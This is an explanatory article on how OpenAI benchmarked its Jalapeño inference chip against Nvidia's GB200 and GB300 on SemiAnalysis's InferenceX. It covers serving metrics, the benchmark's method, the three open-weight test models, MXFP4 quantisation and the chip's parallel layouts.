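# How OpenAI benchmarked its Jalapeño chip against Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX

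## The test in brief, and how language-model serving is measured

Jalapeño is a chip for running large language models, and the first chip OpenAI has designed. The chip company Broadcom helped develop it. OpenAI published the first measured results on 25 August 2026 in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Richard Ho, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary of OpenAI presented results the same day at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design, in a talk titled "You Can Just Build Things … Chips" (Hot Chips, 2026).

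OpenAI reports that at peak throughput, the most text a system can process per second, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt than the Nvidia systems in the comparison. It also reports that Jalapeño's end-to-end latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the last piece of the answer, was 1.7 to 3.6 times lower. OpenAI obtained these ratios with InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

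OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 on its own GPT-OSS 120B, and with the newer GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese labs. Many news reports blur this distinction. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* named only GB300 in the headline but quoted the full ranges for both systems together. ICTbusiness's *OpenAI Says Its Jalapeno Chip Beats Nvidia GB300* listed all three models under a headline about GB300. The 1.9 for work per watt and the 1.7 for latency both come from the GPT-OSS comparison with GB200. Against GB300, the ranges are 1.5 to 1.7 for work per watt and 3.4 to 3.6 for latency, which are the right figures to cite for a win over GB300.

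### The hardware

GB200 and GB300 systems combine Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) with its general-purpose processors (CPUs). The table describes a single accelerator package, the unit that holds the processor and its memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory beside the processor. Jalapeño's figures come from ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a slide-by-slide account of the talk, and the others come from Nvidia's published chip specifications.

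| | Jalapeño | GB200, per GPU | GB300, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rating | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |
| Memory | 216 GiB HBM4 | 192 GB HBM3E | 288 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (trillions of operations per second) | 13,400 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Intended use | Running models | Training and running models | Training and running models |

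Jalapeño moves data to and from memory almost twice as fast as GB300, at half the rated power. It has less memory and slightly lower peak arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis's account of the chip, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), attributes the arithmetic figure to B0, the second version of the silicon, but the published results come from the first version, A0. The chips that OpenAI tested may therefore have had a lower peak.

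The last row of the table affects what a buyer or planner can conclude. Training sets a model's parameters, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño in June, it described a blank-slate design for inference. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* that the chip isn't meant for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that work. GB300 can do both, but an inference benchmark doesn't measure its training performance. Ho told Axios that OpenAI needs the Jalapeño chips too badly to sell them, so no one else can choose them over GB300 for now.

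### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model answers a request in two phases that put very different loads on a chip.

The first phase is prefill. The system runs all the tokens of the prompt through the model in parallel and, as SemiAnalysis explains in *Prefill*, fills the KV cache along the way. The cache holds "keys" and "values", intermediate results that the model's attention layers compute for each token and use again for every later token. Storing them saves the system from reprocessing the whole text for each new token, but it takes up memory. SemiAnalysis' *KV cache* lists the length of the text, the number of requests in progress and the number of layers in the model among the factors that make the cache grow.

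Decode, the second phase, produces the answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the system cannot compute tokens in parallel. It normally makes one pass through the model per token, rereading the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the request's KV cache each time, as SemiAnalysis describes in *Decode*.

Arithmetic limits one phase and memory traffic limits the other because the phases differ in arithmetic intensity, which SemiAnalysis defines as the number of operations performed per byte moved between memory and the computing units. Every chip has a break-even value, its peak arithmetic divided by its memory bandwidth. From the table, that is 15,000 ÷ 8, or about 1,900 operations per byte, for GB300, and 13,400 ÷ 15.4, or about 870, for Jalapeño. Work above the break-even value keeps the arithmetic units busy, while work below it leaves them idle as they wait for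 data.

A weight stored in 4 bits takes up half a byte. For each token, the chip multiplies by the weight once and adds once, which makes four operations per byte. A decode step for a single user therefore falls hundreds of times below break-even on either chip. In prefill, the chip can read the weight once and use it for all 8,000 tokens of a prompt, which gives 32,000 operations per byte, far above break-even. This rough count leaves out the KV cache and assumes that a model applies all its weights to every token, which none of the three models in the test does. The gap between the phases is so wide that correcting for these simplifications doesn't change which resource runs out first.

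Memory bandwidth therefore limits how fast one user can receive tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which takes up about 0.5 TB. A rack of 128 Jalapeño chips has more than 1,000 TB/s of total bandwidth, enough to read the entire model over 2,000 times a second. By the same calculation, the 576 TB/s that NVIDIA gives for a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs allows about 1,150 reads a second. OpenAI's slide, as ServeTheHome reports it, put the ceiling for its 128 chips at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second per user with ordinary decoding, and OpenAI acknowledged that the real system falls well short. Bandwidth is only one source of delay, since the chips working on a token also have to exchange results, and some computing units sit idle during the transfer.

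### Serving many users at once

Reading all the weights to produce one token for one person is wasteful. If forty people are waiting for answers from the same model, the system can read each weight once and use it for all forty. This is called batching, and SemiAnalysis' *Batching* compares it to putting several passengers on one bus. A modern server adds requests to the running batch as they arrive and removes them as they finish, rather than waiting for a full batch.

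Suppose a server needs 10 milliseconds per decode step to read the weights, regardless of the number of users, plus 0.25 milliseconds for each user's cache and arithmetic. Each step gives every user one token, so adding users makes each user's tokens arrive more slowly.

| Users | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.25 ms | 98 | 98 |
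| 40 | 20 ms | 50 | 2,000 |
| 120 | 40 ms | 25 | 3,000 |
| 360 | 100 ms | 10 | 3,600 |

Going from one user to forty halves the speed each person sees but multiplies the total by twenty, which is a good trade for most operators. Going from 120 to 360 adds only a fifth to the total and cuts each user's speed by 60 percent. The total can never reach 4,000 tokens per second, because at 0.25 milliseconds each, that many tokens would take up the entire second. Real servers show the same pattern, but SemiAnalysis points out that when prefill and decode run on the same chips, a new user's long prompt can also interrupt everyone else's decode steps.

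Concurrency is the number of requests in progress at one time. InferenceX tests a system at a series of concurrency levels, and SemiAnalysis plots the results as a curve, with speed per user on one axis and throughput on the other. In the invented example the curve is a straight line, total = 4,000 − 40 × speed per user. Measured curves bend because the time per token doesn't grow so evenly with concurrency, and because engineers change the set-up between levels, for instance by splitting the model across more chips to serve a few users faster.

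Some of the settings they try are plainly bad. If a retuned version of the invented server gave each user 40 tokens per second and 1,800 in total, the 40-user setting in the table would beat it on both counts, and no operator would have a reason to use it. Removing every point that another point beats in this way leaves the Pareto frontier, which SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier* defines as the operating points for which no other measured point is better on both dimensions. Along the frontier, increasing the speed for each user always reduces the total output, and vice versa. The best point on it depends on the product. A voice assistant needs speed, while a company summarising a million documents overnight cares about the total.

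OpenAI says Jalapeño is "on the Pareto frontier", meaning that no Nvidia point in the comparison offers both more speed per user and more throughput per kilowatt. OpenAI counts both prompt and answer tokens in its throughput and divides the total by the chips' power rating.

The headline ratios come from opposite ends of these curves. The figure of 1.5 to 1.9 compares the two systems' highest throughput, which comes with large batches and slow answers. The latency figures come from the fast end. For example, OpenAI's 1.65 seconds for DeepSeek R1 covers an answer of roughly 1,000 tokens, which is possible only close to the top speed it measured, 700 tokens per second for one user. A server cannot deliver its best throughput and its best latency at the same time, so an operator would have to choose a point on the curve.

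### Measures of speed

In the invented example, the time per step is also the time between tokens (TBT), the delay between one output token and the next for a given user. Its inverse is interactivity, measured in tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Interactivity* gives the example of 50 tokens per second, or a new token about every 20 milliseconds. According to the same entry, comparing the throughput of two hardware systems can be misleading if one serves its users faster than the other.

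Inverting the delay between tokens gives the speed of a single request, but inverting an average delay generally doesn't give the average speed. Suppose one request has 10 milliseconds between tokens and another has 30. Their average delay is 20 milliseconds, which inverts to 50 tokens per second, but their speeds are 100 and 33 tokens per second, which average 67. SemiAnalysis makes this point in *Time per output token*. Readers who recompute published speeds from published delays should expect small mismatches from both this effect and rounding.

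Neither measure includes the wait before the answer begins. That is the time to first token (TTFT), which covers any queueing, the prefill phase and, as SemiAnalysis notes in *Time to first token*, any transfer of the KV cache from one group of chips to another. End-to-end latency adds everything up. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft standard that has since expired, defines the average time per output token as the end-to-end latency minus the TTFT, divided by the number of output tokens less one. Rearranged, with TBT standing for that average, this gives:

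**latency ≈ time to first token + (output tokens − 1) × TBT**

The "less one" is there because an answer of 1,000 tokens has 999 gaps. If the first token arrives after 0.3 seconds and the TBT is 2 milliseconds, the answer takes 0.3 + 999 × 0.002, or about 2.3 seconds. With a TBT of 1 millisecond, it takes about 1.3 seconds. Halving the TBT makes the whole answer only about 1.8 times faster because the initial wait hasn't changed. OpenAI's results for GPT-OSS show the same pattern, with a TBT about 2.7 times shorter than GB200's and a latency about 1.7 times lower.

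The initial wait matters more for short answers. At 2 milliseconds per token, a 100-token answer takes 0.5 seconds, including a 0.3-second wait before the first token. The user therefore receives about 200 tokens per second over the whole request, rather than the 500 implied by the time per token. For the 1,000-token answer, the rate is about 435. SemiAnalysis calls this measure *E2E Normalized Interactivity*, defined as output tokens divided by end-to-end latency. OpenAI ran its tests on prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. With these lengths, decode accounts for most of the latency at the fast end of the curve. Both lengths are nominal, so calculating the time to first token from an output of exactly 1,000 tokens can give an impossible result. For Kimi K2.5 on GB300, the published latency of 5.31 seconds and TBT of 5.48 milliseconds give a negative time to first token.

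## What InferenceX runs and records

SemiAnalysis launched the benchmark as InferenceMAX on 9 October 2025 and renamed it InferenceX with version 2 in February 2026. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) explained that SemiAnalysis built it because serving software improves every few days, so a result from a fixed date soon understates what a chip can do. SemiAnalysis therefore reran the whole suite every night on hundreds of chips. By version 2, a full run took almost 1,000 GPUs, and *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) called the nightly schedule too slow and wasteful. SemiAnalysis now repeats a test only when someone changes its settings or software.

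Much of the hardware comes from the companies whose chips the benchmark ranks. At launch, AMD provided its own GPUs, and Nvidia provided B200 GPUs and access to a rack of GB200s through Oracle's cloud. Nvidia later added GB300 systems. Cloud companies including CoreWeave, Crusoe and Together AI gave computing time. Engineers from both chipmakers help tune and debug the entries for their own products.

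OpenAI endorsed InferenceX at the benchmark's launch, before OpenAI had a chip to enter. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters* includes a statement from Peter Hoeschele, a vice-president at OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, in favour of open comparisons of speed, cost and tokens per megawatt. OpenAI's support doesn't set it apart from its competitors, because the chief executives of Nvidia and AMD also endorsed the benchmark at launch, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2.5, has since done the same.

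### How a run works

Each run starts from a recipe, which fixes the model, the chip, the numerical precision, the serving engine and the parallel layout. Precision is the number of bits per weight, usually 4 or 8. The serving engine is the program that receives requests, groups them into batches and runs them on the chips. For GPUs, SemiAnalysis mostly uses the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, along with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The parallel layout is the number of chips that share the model and the way they divide it. Tensor parallelism, for example, splits each layer across several chips that work on the same token. Some recipes also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which is called disaggregation.

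A script starts the server with these settings, then starts a client program that simulates users by sending prompts made of random tokens. The client keeps a fixed number of requests open rather than imitating the irregular arrival of real traffic. At a concurrency of 64, it sends 64 requests at once and another each time one finishes, so the server has 64 in progress until the run nears its end. The client records when each request starts, when its tokens arrive and when it ends. If the client falls behind, its delay makes the server look slower, a risk that grows with the number of open requests.

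The run has to be long enough that one-off start-up work, such as compiling code on first use, hardly affects the result. Chen and colleagues learned this from a dispute over Nvidia's DeepSeek entry, which included a warm-up phase. AMD hadn't realised it could include one too. SemiAnalysis and the two companies agreed to ban warm-ups and make the DeepSeek test up to five times longer. Chen and colleagues took the blame for not having stated a rule.

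SemiAnalysis then repeats the run at other concurrencies, typically 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and higher, and with other layouts. The launch version had three models, seven chip types, three pairs of request lengths, two precisions, four concurrencies and four layouts, which would have made 2,016 jobs if every model had used every option. SemiAnalysis draws each system's Pareto frontier from the results.

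Because a fast server can still give bad answers, version 2 added an accuracy check to representative recipes, using a set of school-level maths problems called GSM8K. The check exposed faults in some of the code for running GPT-OSS. Patel and colleagues concede that GSM8K is very easy, so small losses of accuracy from low precision may not change the score.

### How long the requests are

OpenAI labels its workload "nominal 8k/1k". In InferenceX, 8k/1k means at most 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, which SemiAnalysis chose to represent summarising. The other two standard workloads are 1k/1k, for chat, and 1k/8k, for long reasoning.

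Patel and colleagues draw each request's prompt and answer lengths uniformly at random from 80 to 100 percent of their nominal values. Prompts therefore have between about 6,550 and 8,192 tokens, and answers between about 820 and 1,024. The average prompt has 7,373 tokens and the average answer 922, for a total of about 8,294 tokens per request, ten percent below the nominal 9,216.

This explains the negative time to first token for Kimi K2.5 on GB300 in the previous section. At 5.48 milliseconds between tokens, decoding an answer of 1,024 tokens would take 5.61 seconds, more than the published latency of 5.31 seconds. Decoding 922 tokens takes 5.05 seconds, which leaves a plausible 0.26 seconds for the first token. The Nvidia figures for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek R1 are also impossible with 1,024 output tokens but possible with 922. The average lengths are therefore the right ones to use when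 recomputing OpenAI's latencies.

Neither OpenAI's labels nor the two SemiAnalysis articles on the method specify whether a plotted latency is the mean or the median across the requests in a run. The difference is probably small for the headline latencies, which come from the fast end of the curve. Few requests share the chips there, so latency depends mainly on the length of the answer, and lengths spread evenly over a range have the same mean and median. At high concurrency, some requests wait much longer than others, which can pull the mean well above the median. For the time to first token, SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* specifies the 99th percentile, which only one request in a hundred exceeds.

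### What SemiAnalysis calculates from each run

The client's records give interactivity and end-to-end latency directly. The other quantities also depend on the number of chips and on SemiAnalysis's estimates of power and cost.

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Throughput per GPU | Tokens per second ÷ number of GPUs |
| Throughput per megawatt | Throughput per GPU ÷ megawatts per GPU |
| Cost per million tokens | Hourly cost per GPU ÷ millions of tokens per GPU per hour |
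| Joules per token | Watts per GPU ÷ tokens per second per GPU |

SemiAnalysis reports throughput for input tokens, output tokens and both combined. When a system uses disaggregation, Patel and colleagues divide output throughput by the number of decode GPUs alone, which can make it look inflated. If 20 of 28 GPUs worked on prefill, dividing by the other 8 would give a figure 3.5 times as high as dividing by all 28. Total throughput avoids this problem because it counts both input and output tokens and divides by all the GPUs.

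Chen and colleagues calculate power per GPU by adding a share of the power for CPUs, networking, cooling and electrical losses to that of the GPU itself. They use the components' power ratings rather than measurements. OpenAI's figure per kilowatt instead counts only the rating of the accelerator package.

The cost depends on who runs the chips, so SemiAnalysis estimates it separately for very large companies that own their chips, smaller cloud companies that own theirs, and customers who rent on three-year contracts. A GPU that costs $3 an hour and processes 10,000 tokens a second would process 36 million tokens an hour, at about 8 cents per million. Chen and colleagues treat cost per million tokens as the measure that matters most to customers, because a GPU with one and a half times the throughput is a worse buy if it costs twice as much per hour. OpenAI published no cost figures with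 its Jalapeño results.

*Calculating Watt-hours per query from InferenceMAX results*, by the GitHub user asb, tabulates December 2025 runs from the raw files. The rows below show a real curve for DeepSeek R1 on GB200 with 4-bit weights, the 8k/1k workload, disaggregation and ordinary decoding. They illustrate the method but are not the baseline for Jalapeño, because OpenAI compared it with GB300 on this model. The last column is calculated from the others.

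| Concurrency | GPUs | Tokens per second per user | Latency | Total tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,150 | 28 | 19.6 | 53.2 s | about 12,000 |
| 2,150 | 48 | 30.3 | 34.3 s | about 10,800 |
| 1,075 | 40 | 41.6 | 24.6 s | about 9,100 |
| 538 | 48 | 58.8 | 17.5 s | about 5,300 |
| 256 | 48 | 64.8 | 15.3 s | about 2,900 |
| 102 | 28 | 81.6 | 18.3 s | about 1,700 |
| 48 | 28 | 94.0 | 10.8 s | about 1,300 |

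In the first row, 2,150 requests are open at a time and each takes 53.2 seconds, so about 40 finish every second. Multiplying by 8,294 tokens per request and dividing by 28 GPUs gives roughly 12,000 tokens per second per GPU. The true values are probably a little lower, because fewer requests are open near the end of a run.

Users in the last row get their tokens almost five times faster than users in the first, and each GPU does about a ninth of the work. The row with 102 requests shows that plotting speed against throughput can hide a slow start. It is on the frontier for those two measures because no faster row has a higher throughput. But its requests take 18.3 seconds, longer than in the row with 538 requests, which has three times the throughput. Decoding 922 tokens at 81.6 per second takes about 11 seconds, so users must have waited about 7 seconds for the first token. An operator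 who cared about the time to a complete answer would not choose that setting. The end-to-end latencies OpenAI also published are useful because they include this wait.

The same rows help confirm that OpenAI's "mixed" throughput, which it doesn't define, counts both input and output tokens. OpenAI's peak for DeepSeek R1 on GB300 is 11,781 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt, or about 16,500 per GPU at 1.4 kilowatts per package. The first row of the table shows about 12,000 input and output tokens per second per GPU on the older GB200, of which only 1,300 are output. If "mixed" means input plus output, GB300's throughput is about 1.4 times what GB200's was eight months earlier, which is believable for a newer chip with better software. If it means output alone, GB300's throughput is more than twelve times GB200's, which is implausible.

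Prompts make up eight of every nine tokens in that count, so Jalapeño's peak of 85,448 mixed tokens per second per kilowatt on GPT-OSS includes only about 9,500 output tokens. If both systems handled the same mix of requests, counting only output tokens would not change Jalapeño's ratio to Nvidia. But comparing 85,448 with another company's output-only figure would overstate Jalapeño's performance by a factor of nine.

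### What an outsider can repeat

SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. It runs the tests through GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs and shows their logs publicly. Each GPU point on the dashboard links to the run that produced it, where readers can see the log, software versions and exact commands, and download the latencies, token counts and power readings. GitHub deletes the logs and raw files after 90 days, but SemiAnalysis keeps the results in its database and lets anyone download them.

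To repeat a GPU result, an outsider rents or borrows the same hardware, copies the repository and runs the script for that recipe. The script fixes the software image, command line and parallel layout, so the main remaining differences are in the machines. AMD keeps a copy of the repository under ROCm, its GPU software project. ROCm's *InferenceX™, Open Source Continuous Inference Benchmark & Performance Research Platform* repeats SemiAnalysis's rule that only runs from the original repository are official, because a different set-up elsewhere may give worse results. People who publish their own runs must label them unofficial.

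Anyone can reuse the data without hardware. For example, asb calculated the energy per request from the published files and an estimate of power use. For DeepSeek R1 on GB200 with the 8k/1k workload, it ranged from 0.46 to 24.7 watt-hours depending on the software and the number of users. A single figure for the energy of a query would have hidden this more than fiftyfold difference.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the Jalapeño runs, because nobody else has the chip or the software. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI has only engineering samples so far and runs models on them with Teacup, its internal serving engine. OpenAI isn't selling the chips, so outsiders can't rent one either. OpenAI supplied the Jalapeño numbers to SemiAnalysis, whose staff watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab. SemiAnalysis now lists Jalapeño and Teacup among the chips and engines it covers, alongside its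 promise that every point on the dashboard comes from a public run. Even a complete public log would only let outsiders inspect the Jalapeño runs, not repeat them. Anyone with access to GB200 and GB300 systems and the right recipes can repeat the Nvidia runs.

### Compared with MLPerf

The best-known alternative is MLPerf Inference, a contest that the industry consortium MLCommons runs twice a year. In its main division, companies run the same models on the same datasets, must reach a set accuracy, and report the throughput their systems sustain within fixed latency limits. Other participants review the results before publication.

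Benchmark results can change a lot in six months. Between December 2025 and January 2026, better software almost doubled AMD's throughput for DeepSeek R1 at some speeds, and GB200's peak throughput rose by 20 percent in little more than a month. Results on new models change even faster. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports that AMD's MI355X went from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 26 days. A twice-yearly contest would have recorded only one point in that rise. Because InferenceX is updated so often, two people who quote it for the same chip may have quite different numbers, so any comparison needs the date of each result.

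The full curve is the other advantage over MLPerf. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, a GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as much as a B200, a closely related GPU in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second, the difference had almost disappeared and the rack was more expensive. A contest with one latency limit could have produced either result, depending on the limit chosen. OpenAI presents Jalapeño as good at both ends of the range, so a single limit would leave most of that claim untested.

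MLPerf's language-model tests are more realistic in one respect, because they use text from real datasets. InferenceX uses random prompts that share no text, so SemiAnalysis turns off prefix caching, which reuses stored work when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. In a real conversation, most of each new prompt repeats what came before, and a server with a good cache can skip that part of prefill. Patel and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what a system can do in practice. But real performance may exceed that bound by more on some systems than on others. Patel and colleagues expected AMD's MI355X, with 288 GB of memory, to gain on the 192 GB B200 once long conversations filled the cache. By the same reasoning, 8k/1k may understate GB300's performance relative to Jalapeño's, because GB300 has more memory. SemiAnalysis has since added AgentX,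 which replays long coding sessions, to cover this kind of work.

Uneven tuning is harder to fix. SemiAnalysis asks vendors to submit settings close to those in their public guides, and criticises static benchmarks because companies often enter software built only for the test. Some vendors still put much more work into their entries than others. Nvidia chose specific settings to trace the GB200 frontier for DeepSeek R1. In February 2026, AMD's MI355X was still running GPT-OSS on a modified build of vLLM from September 2025, because newer official versions crashed on the chip.

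Nvidia's newest hardware had the same problem. Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes GB300, has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of its predecessor on paper, but Patel and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.1 times in February and suspected immature software. A chip's lead on an InferenceX chart therefore depends partly on its software, and engineers could narrow it by tuning the software for the slower chip.

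## The three models and how Jalapeño was set up to run them

Axios reported that OpenAI used open models so it could compare Jalapeño with rival chips. Outsiders can't run OpenAI's commercial models on Nvidia hardware, so results on those models would have had no public baseline.

ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips slides gives OpenAI's reason for choosing each model. GPT-OSS 120B tests how low latency can go. DeepSeek R1 is a good case for draft models, which are small models that propose tokens for the large one to check. Kimi K2.5, the largest, shows how well the system scales across many chips. OpenAI also noted that it had not designed any of the three together with Jalapeño. That assurance is weaker for GPT-OSS, because OpenAI released the model three months before sending the chip's design to be manufactured, so the chip's designers may well have known its architecture.

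| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI |
| Release | August 2025 | May 2025 (version 0528) | January 2026 |
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 671 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Attention | Grouped-query, with a 128-token window in every other layer | Multi-head latent | Multi-head latent |
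| Original format of most weights | MXFP4 | 8-bit floating point | 4-bit integer |
| Format in the test | MXFP4 | MXFP4 | MXFP4 |
| Approximate size of weights in the test | 65 GB | 360 GB | 530 GB |

The GPT-OSS details come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the Kimi details come from NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* (2026). DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, whose parameter counts appear in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). OpenAI labels its charts only "DeepSeek R1", but SemiAnalysis' *Inference Performance* lists version 0528 as the one InferenceX runs. The sizes for DeepSeek and Kimi assume 4.25 bits for every weight and are probably a little low, because 4-bit versions usually keep some layers at higher precision.

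Each Jalapeño chip has 216 GiB (about 232 GB) of memory, so the weights of GPT-OSS fit on one chip, DeepSeek R1's on two and Kimi K2.5's on three. OpenAI used more chips than this minimum to gain speed and make room for users' KV caches.

The attention type determines how big those caches get. In GPT-OSS, 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own. Half of the 36 layers also attend to only the last 128 tokens, so they store almost nothing for a long prompt. At 16 bits per value, an 8,000-token prompt takes up about 0.3 GB. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector per token instead of full keys and values. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), DeepSeek introduced MLA with its V2 model to shrink the cache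 without losing quality.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

All three are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their weights sit in parallel blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each layer of GPT-OSS has 128 experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and picks the top four, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Kimi K2.5 picks 8 of 384 experts and adds one shared expert that processes every token. Each token therefore uses about 4 percent of GPT-OSS's parameters and 3 percent of Kimi's.

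This greatly reduces the data a chip has to read when it serves a single user. GPT-OSS needs about 5 GB of weights for each token. A single Jalapeño chip could read them in about 0.33 milliseconds and eight chips in 0.04 milliseconds, but the shortest time between tokens that OpenAI measured was 0.69 milliseconds. Delays other than reading weights, such as exchanges between chips, must take up most of that time, which is why GPT-OSS is a good test of latency limits.

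Small batches help less than they would for a model without experts, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If the router chose at random, a batch of 32 tokens would need about 64 percent of the experts in a GPT-OSS layer, and a batch of 100 would need about 96 percent. The chips must therefore read more weights as a batch grows, until it uses nearly all the experts. Even in the batch of 100, each expert would receive only about three tokens on average. Chips with very large matrix units waste much of their capacity on such small jobs. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's matrix unit supports smaller shapes than Google's TPU, which should reduce the waste.

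### The MXFP4 number format

MXFP4 stores weights in blocks of 32. Each weight gets four bits, which can represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each block also has an 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies all 32 values. The scale adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which gives the 4.25 bits in OpenAI's model card.

The rounding is coarse because so few values are available. If a block's scale is 1/64, for example, a weight of 0.040 becomes 3/64, or about 0.047, an error of 17 percent. But the weights take up about half as much memory as they would at 8 bits, so a chip can read them almost twice as fast. Chips such as Jalapeño and GB300 also do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit arithmetic.

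MXFP4 changes the three models by different amounts. OpenAI did the later stages of GPT-OSS's training with the expert weights already in MXFP4, so the model could adapt to the rounding. DeepSeek released R1 in 8 bits, and converting it discards information the original model used. Kimi K2.5 already has 4-bit weights, but they are evenly spaced integers and MXFP4's values are unevenly spaced, so conversion rounds the weights a second time. For example, an integer 5 has to become 4 or 6 if the scale stays the same.

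AMD has already made a converted version of Kimi K2.5 for its own chips, and *Serve Kimi-K2.5-MXFP4 on MI355X with ATOM* describes how to run it. AMD converted the experts but not the attention layers, the router or the output layer. Its version also rounds activations, the intermediate values that pass through the model, to 4 bits. OpenAI labels its Kimi results only "MXFP4" and doesn't specify whose conversion it used or whether it rounded the activations. Both choices affect speed and accuracy, so anyone trying to match the test on other hardware would need to know them.

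### The chips and the rack

OpenAI sent the A0 design for manufacturing in November 2025. According to Shan and colleagues, it had worked with the engineering samples for only three months when it published its results. B0 was already in production by then, and Shan and colleagues say its performance per watt is roughly 25 percent higher than A0's. If the full gain applied to Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput would rise from about 1.5 to 1.9 times, but OpenAI has published no B0 runs.

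Eight Jalapeño chips share a tray, and 16 trays make a rack of 128. A second rack beside it holds the general-purpose processors, one tray for each tray of Jalapeño chips. Each chip can exchange data with the others in its rack at 600 GB/s, and slower links connect up to 16 racks, or 2,048 chips, at 200 GB/s per chip. Even the faster links have about a twenty-fifth of the bandwidth that a chip has to its own memory, so a layout that moves a lot of data between chips can easily lose the time it was meant to save.

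### Dividing a model among the chips

OpenAI's first configurations for large models used TP8, tensor parallelism across the eight chips in one tray. Each chip computes a partial result for its share of a layer, and the chips then add their results, usually twice per layer. Kimi K2.5 has 61 layers, so each token would need 122 exchanges. At OpenAI's fastest speed for Kimi, 1.44 milliseconds per token, that leaves less than 12 microseconds for each exchange and the calculation before it.

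Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers had a large model running across 32 chips (TP32) within eight days. This quadruples the memory bandwidth available for each token, but speed rises less than fourfold because each chip has a smaller piece of work and every exchange involves more chips. Shan and colleagues describe TP32 as a full rack-scale configuration, though it occupies four of a rack's 16 trays.

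For GPT-OSS at high concurrency, OpenAI used 8-way expert parallelism (EP8). Each chip stores 16 whole experts of the 128 in every layer, and the chips send each token to wherever its four experts are. Tensor parallelism would cut every expert into eight slices. Keeping the experts whole lets each chip work on larger matrices, which uses its arithmetic units better. The disadvantage is that load can be uneven: if many tokens in a batch are routed to experts on the same chip, the other seven have to wait for it. With only a few users, EP8 helps little, and splitting each token's work across the chips is faster.

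OpenAI did not use disaggregation, so the same chips handled prefill and decode. This surprised Shan and colleagues, because disaggregation gives Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs a significant boost. OpenAI argues that the balance between prefill and decode changes through the day, so with two fixed groups of chips, a rush of long prompts would overload the prefill group while the decode group sat idle. Using the same chips for both also avoids sending each request's KV cache over the network. InferenceX's 8k/1k workload is the easiest case for disaggregation, because its ratio of input to output is nearly constant and an operator can size the two groups in advance. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the benefit of the flexibility OpenAI designed for.

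OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips produced each point on its curves. This matters little for throughput per kilowatt, which already accounts for the power rating of all the chips used, but latency figures are not adjusted for the number of chips. A TP32 group has a combined rating of 22.4 kilowatts, compared with 5.6 for TP8, and an operator who uses the larger group to give one person faster answers needs four times as many chips.

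Readers can sometimes work out how many chips OpenAI used. On DeepSeek R1, its best latency was 1.65 seconds. If the system was running only one request at a time, the average request length of 8,294 input and output tokens implies about 5,000 tokens per second. That is about 900 tokens per second per kilowatt on eight chips and about 220 on 32, so the height of OpenAI's curve at its fastest point should show which layout it used. This method works only where the concurrency is known. Shan and colleagues confirm a concurrency of 1 for DeepSeek R1's speed of over 700 tokens per second, but most other points have no published concurrency.

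### Writing the software

A new chip can't run existing GPU software, so OpenAI had to supply everything from its serving engine, Teacup, down to the kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations such as attention. OpenAI writes the kernels in Gluon, its own language, which builds on its earlier GPU language, Triton. Gluon lets the programmer specify where each piece of data sits on the chip and which core works on it. This control helps on Jalapeño because each group of cores has fast access to its own section of memory, and a badly placed weight takes longer to reach.

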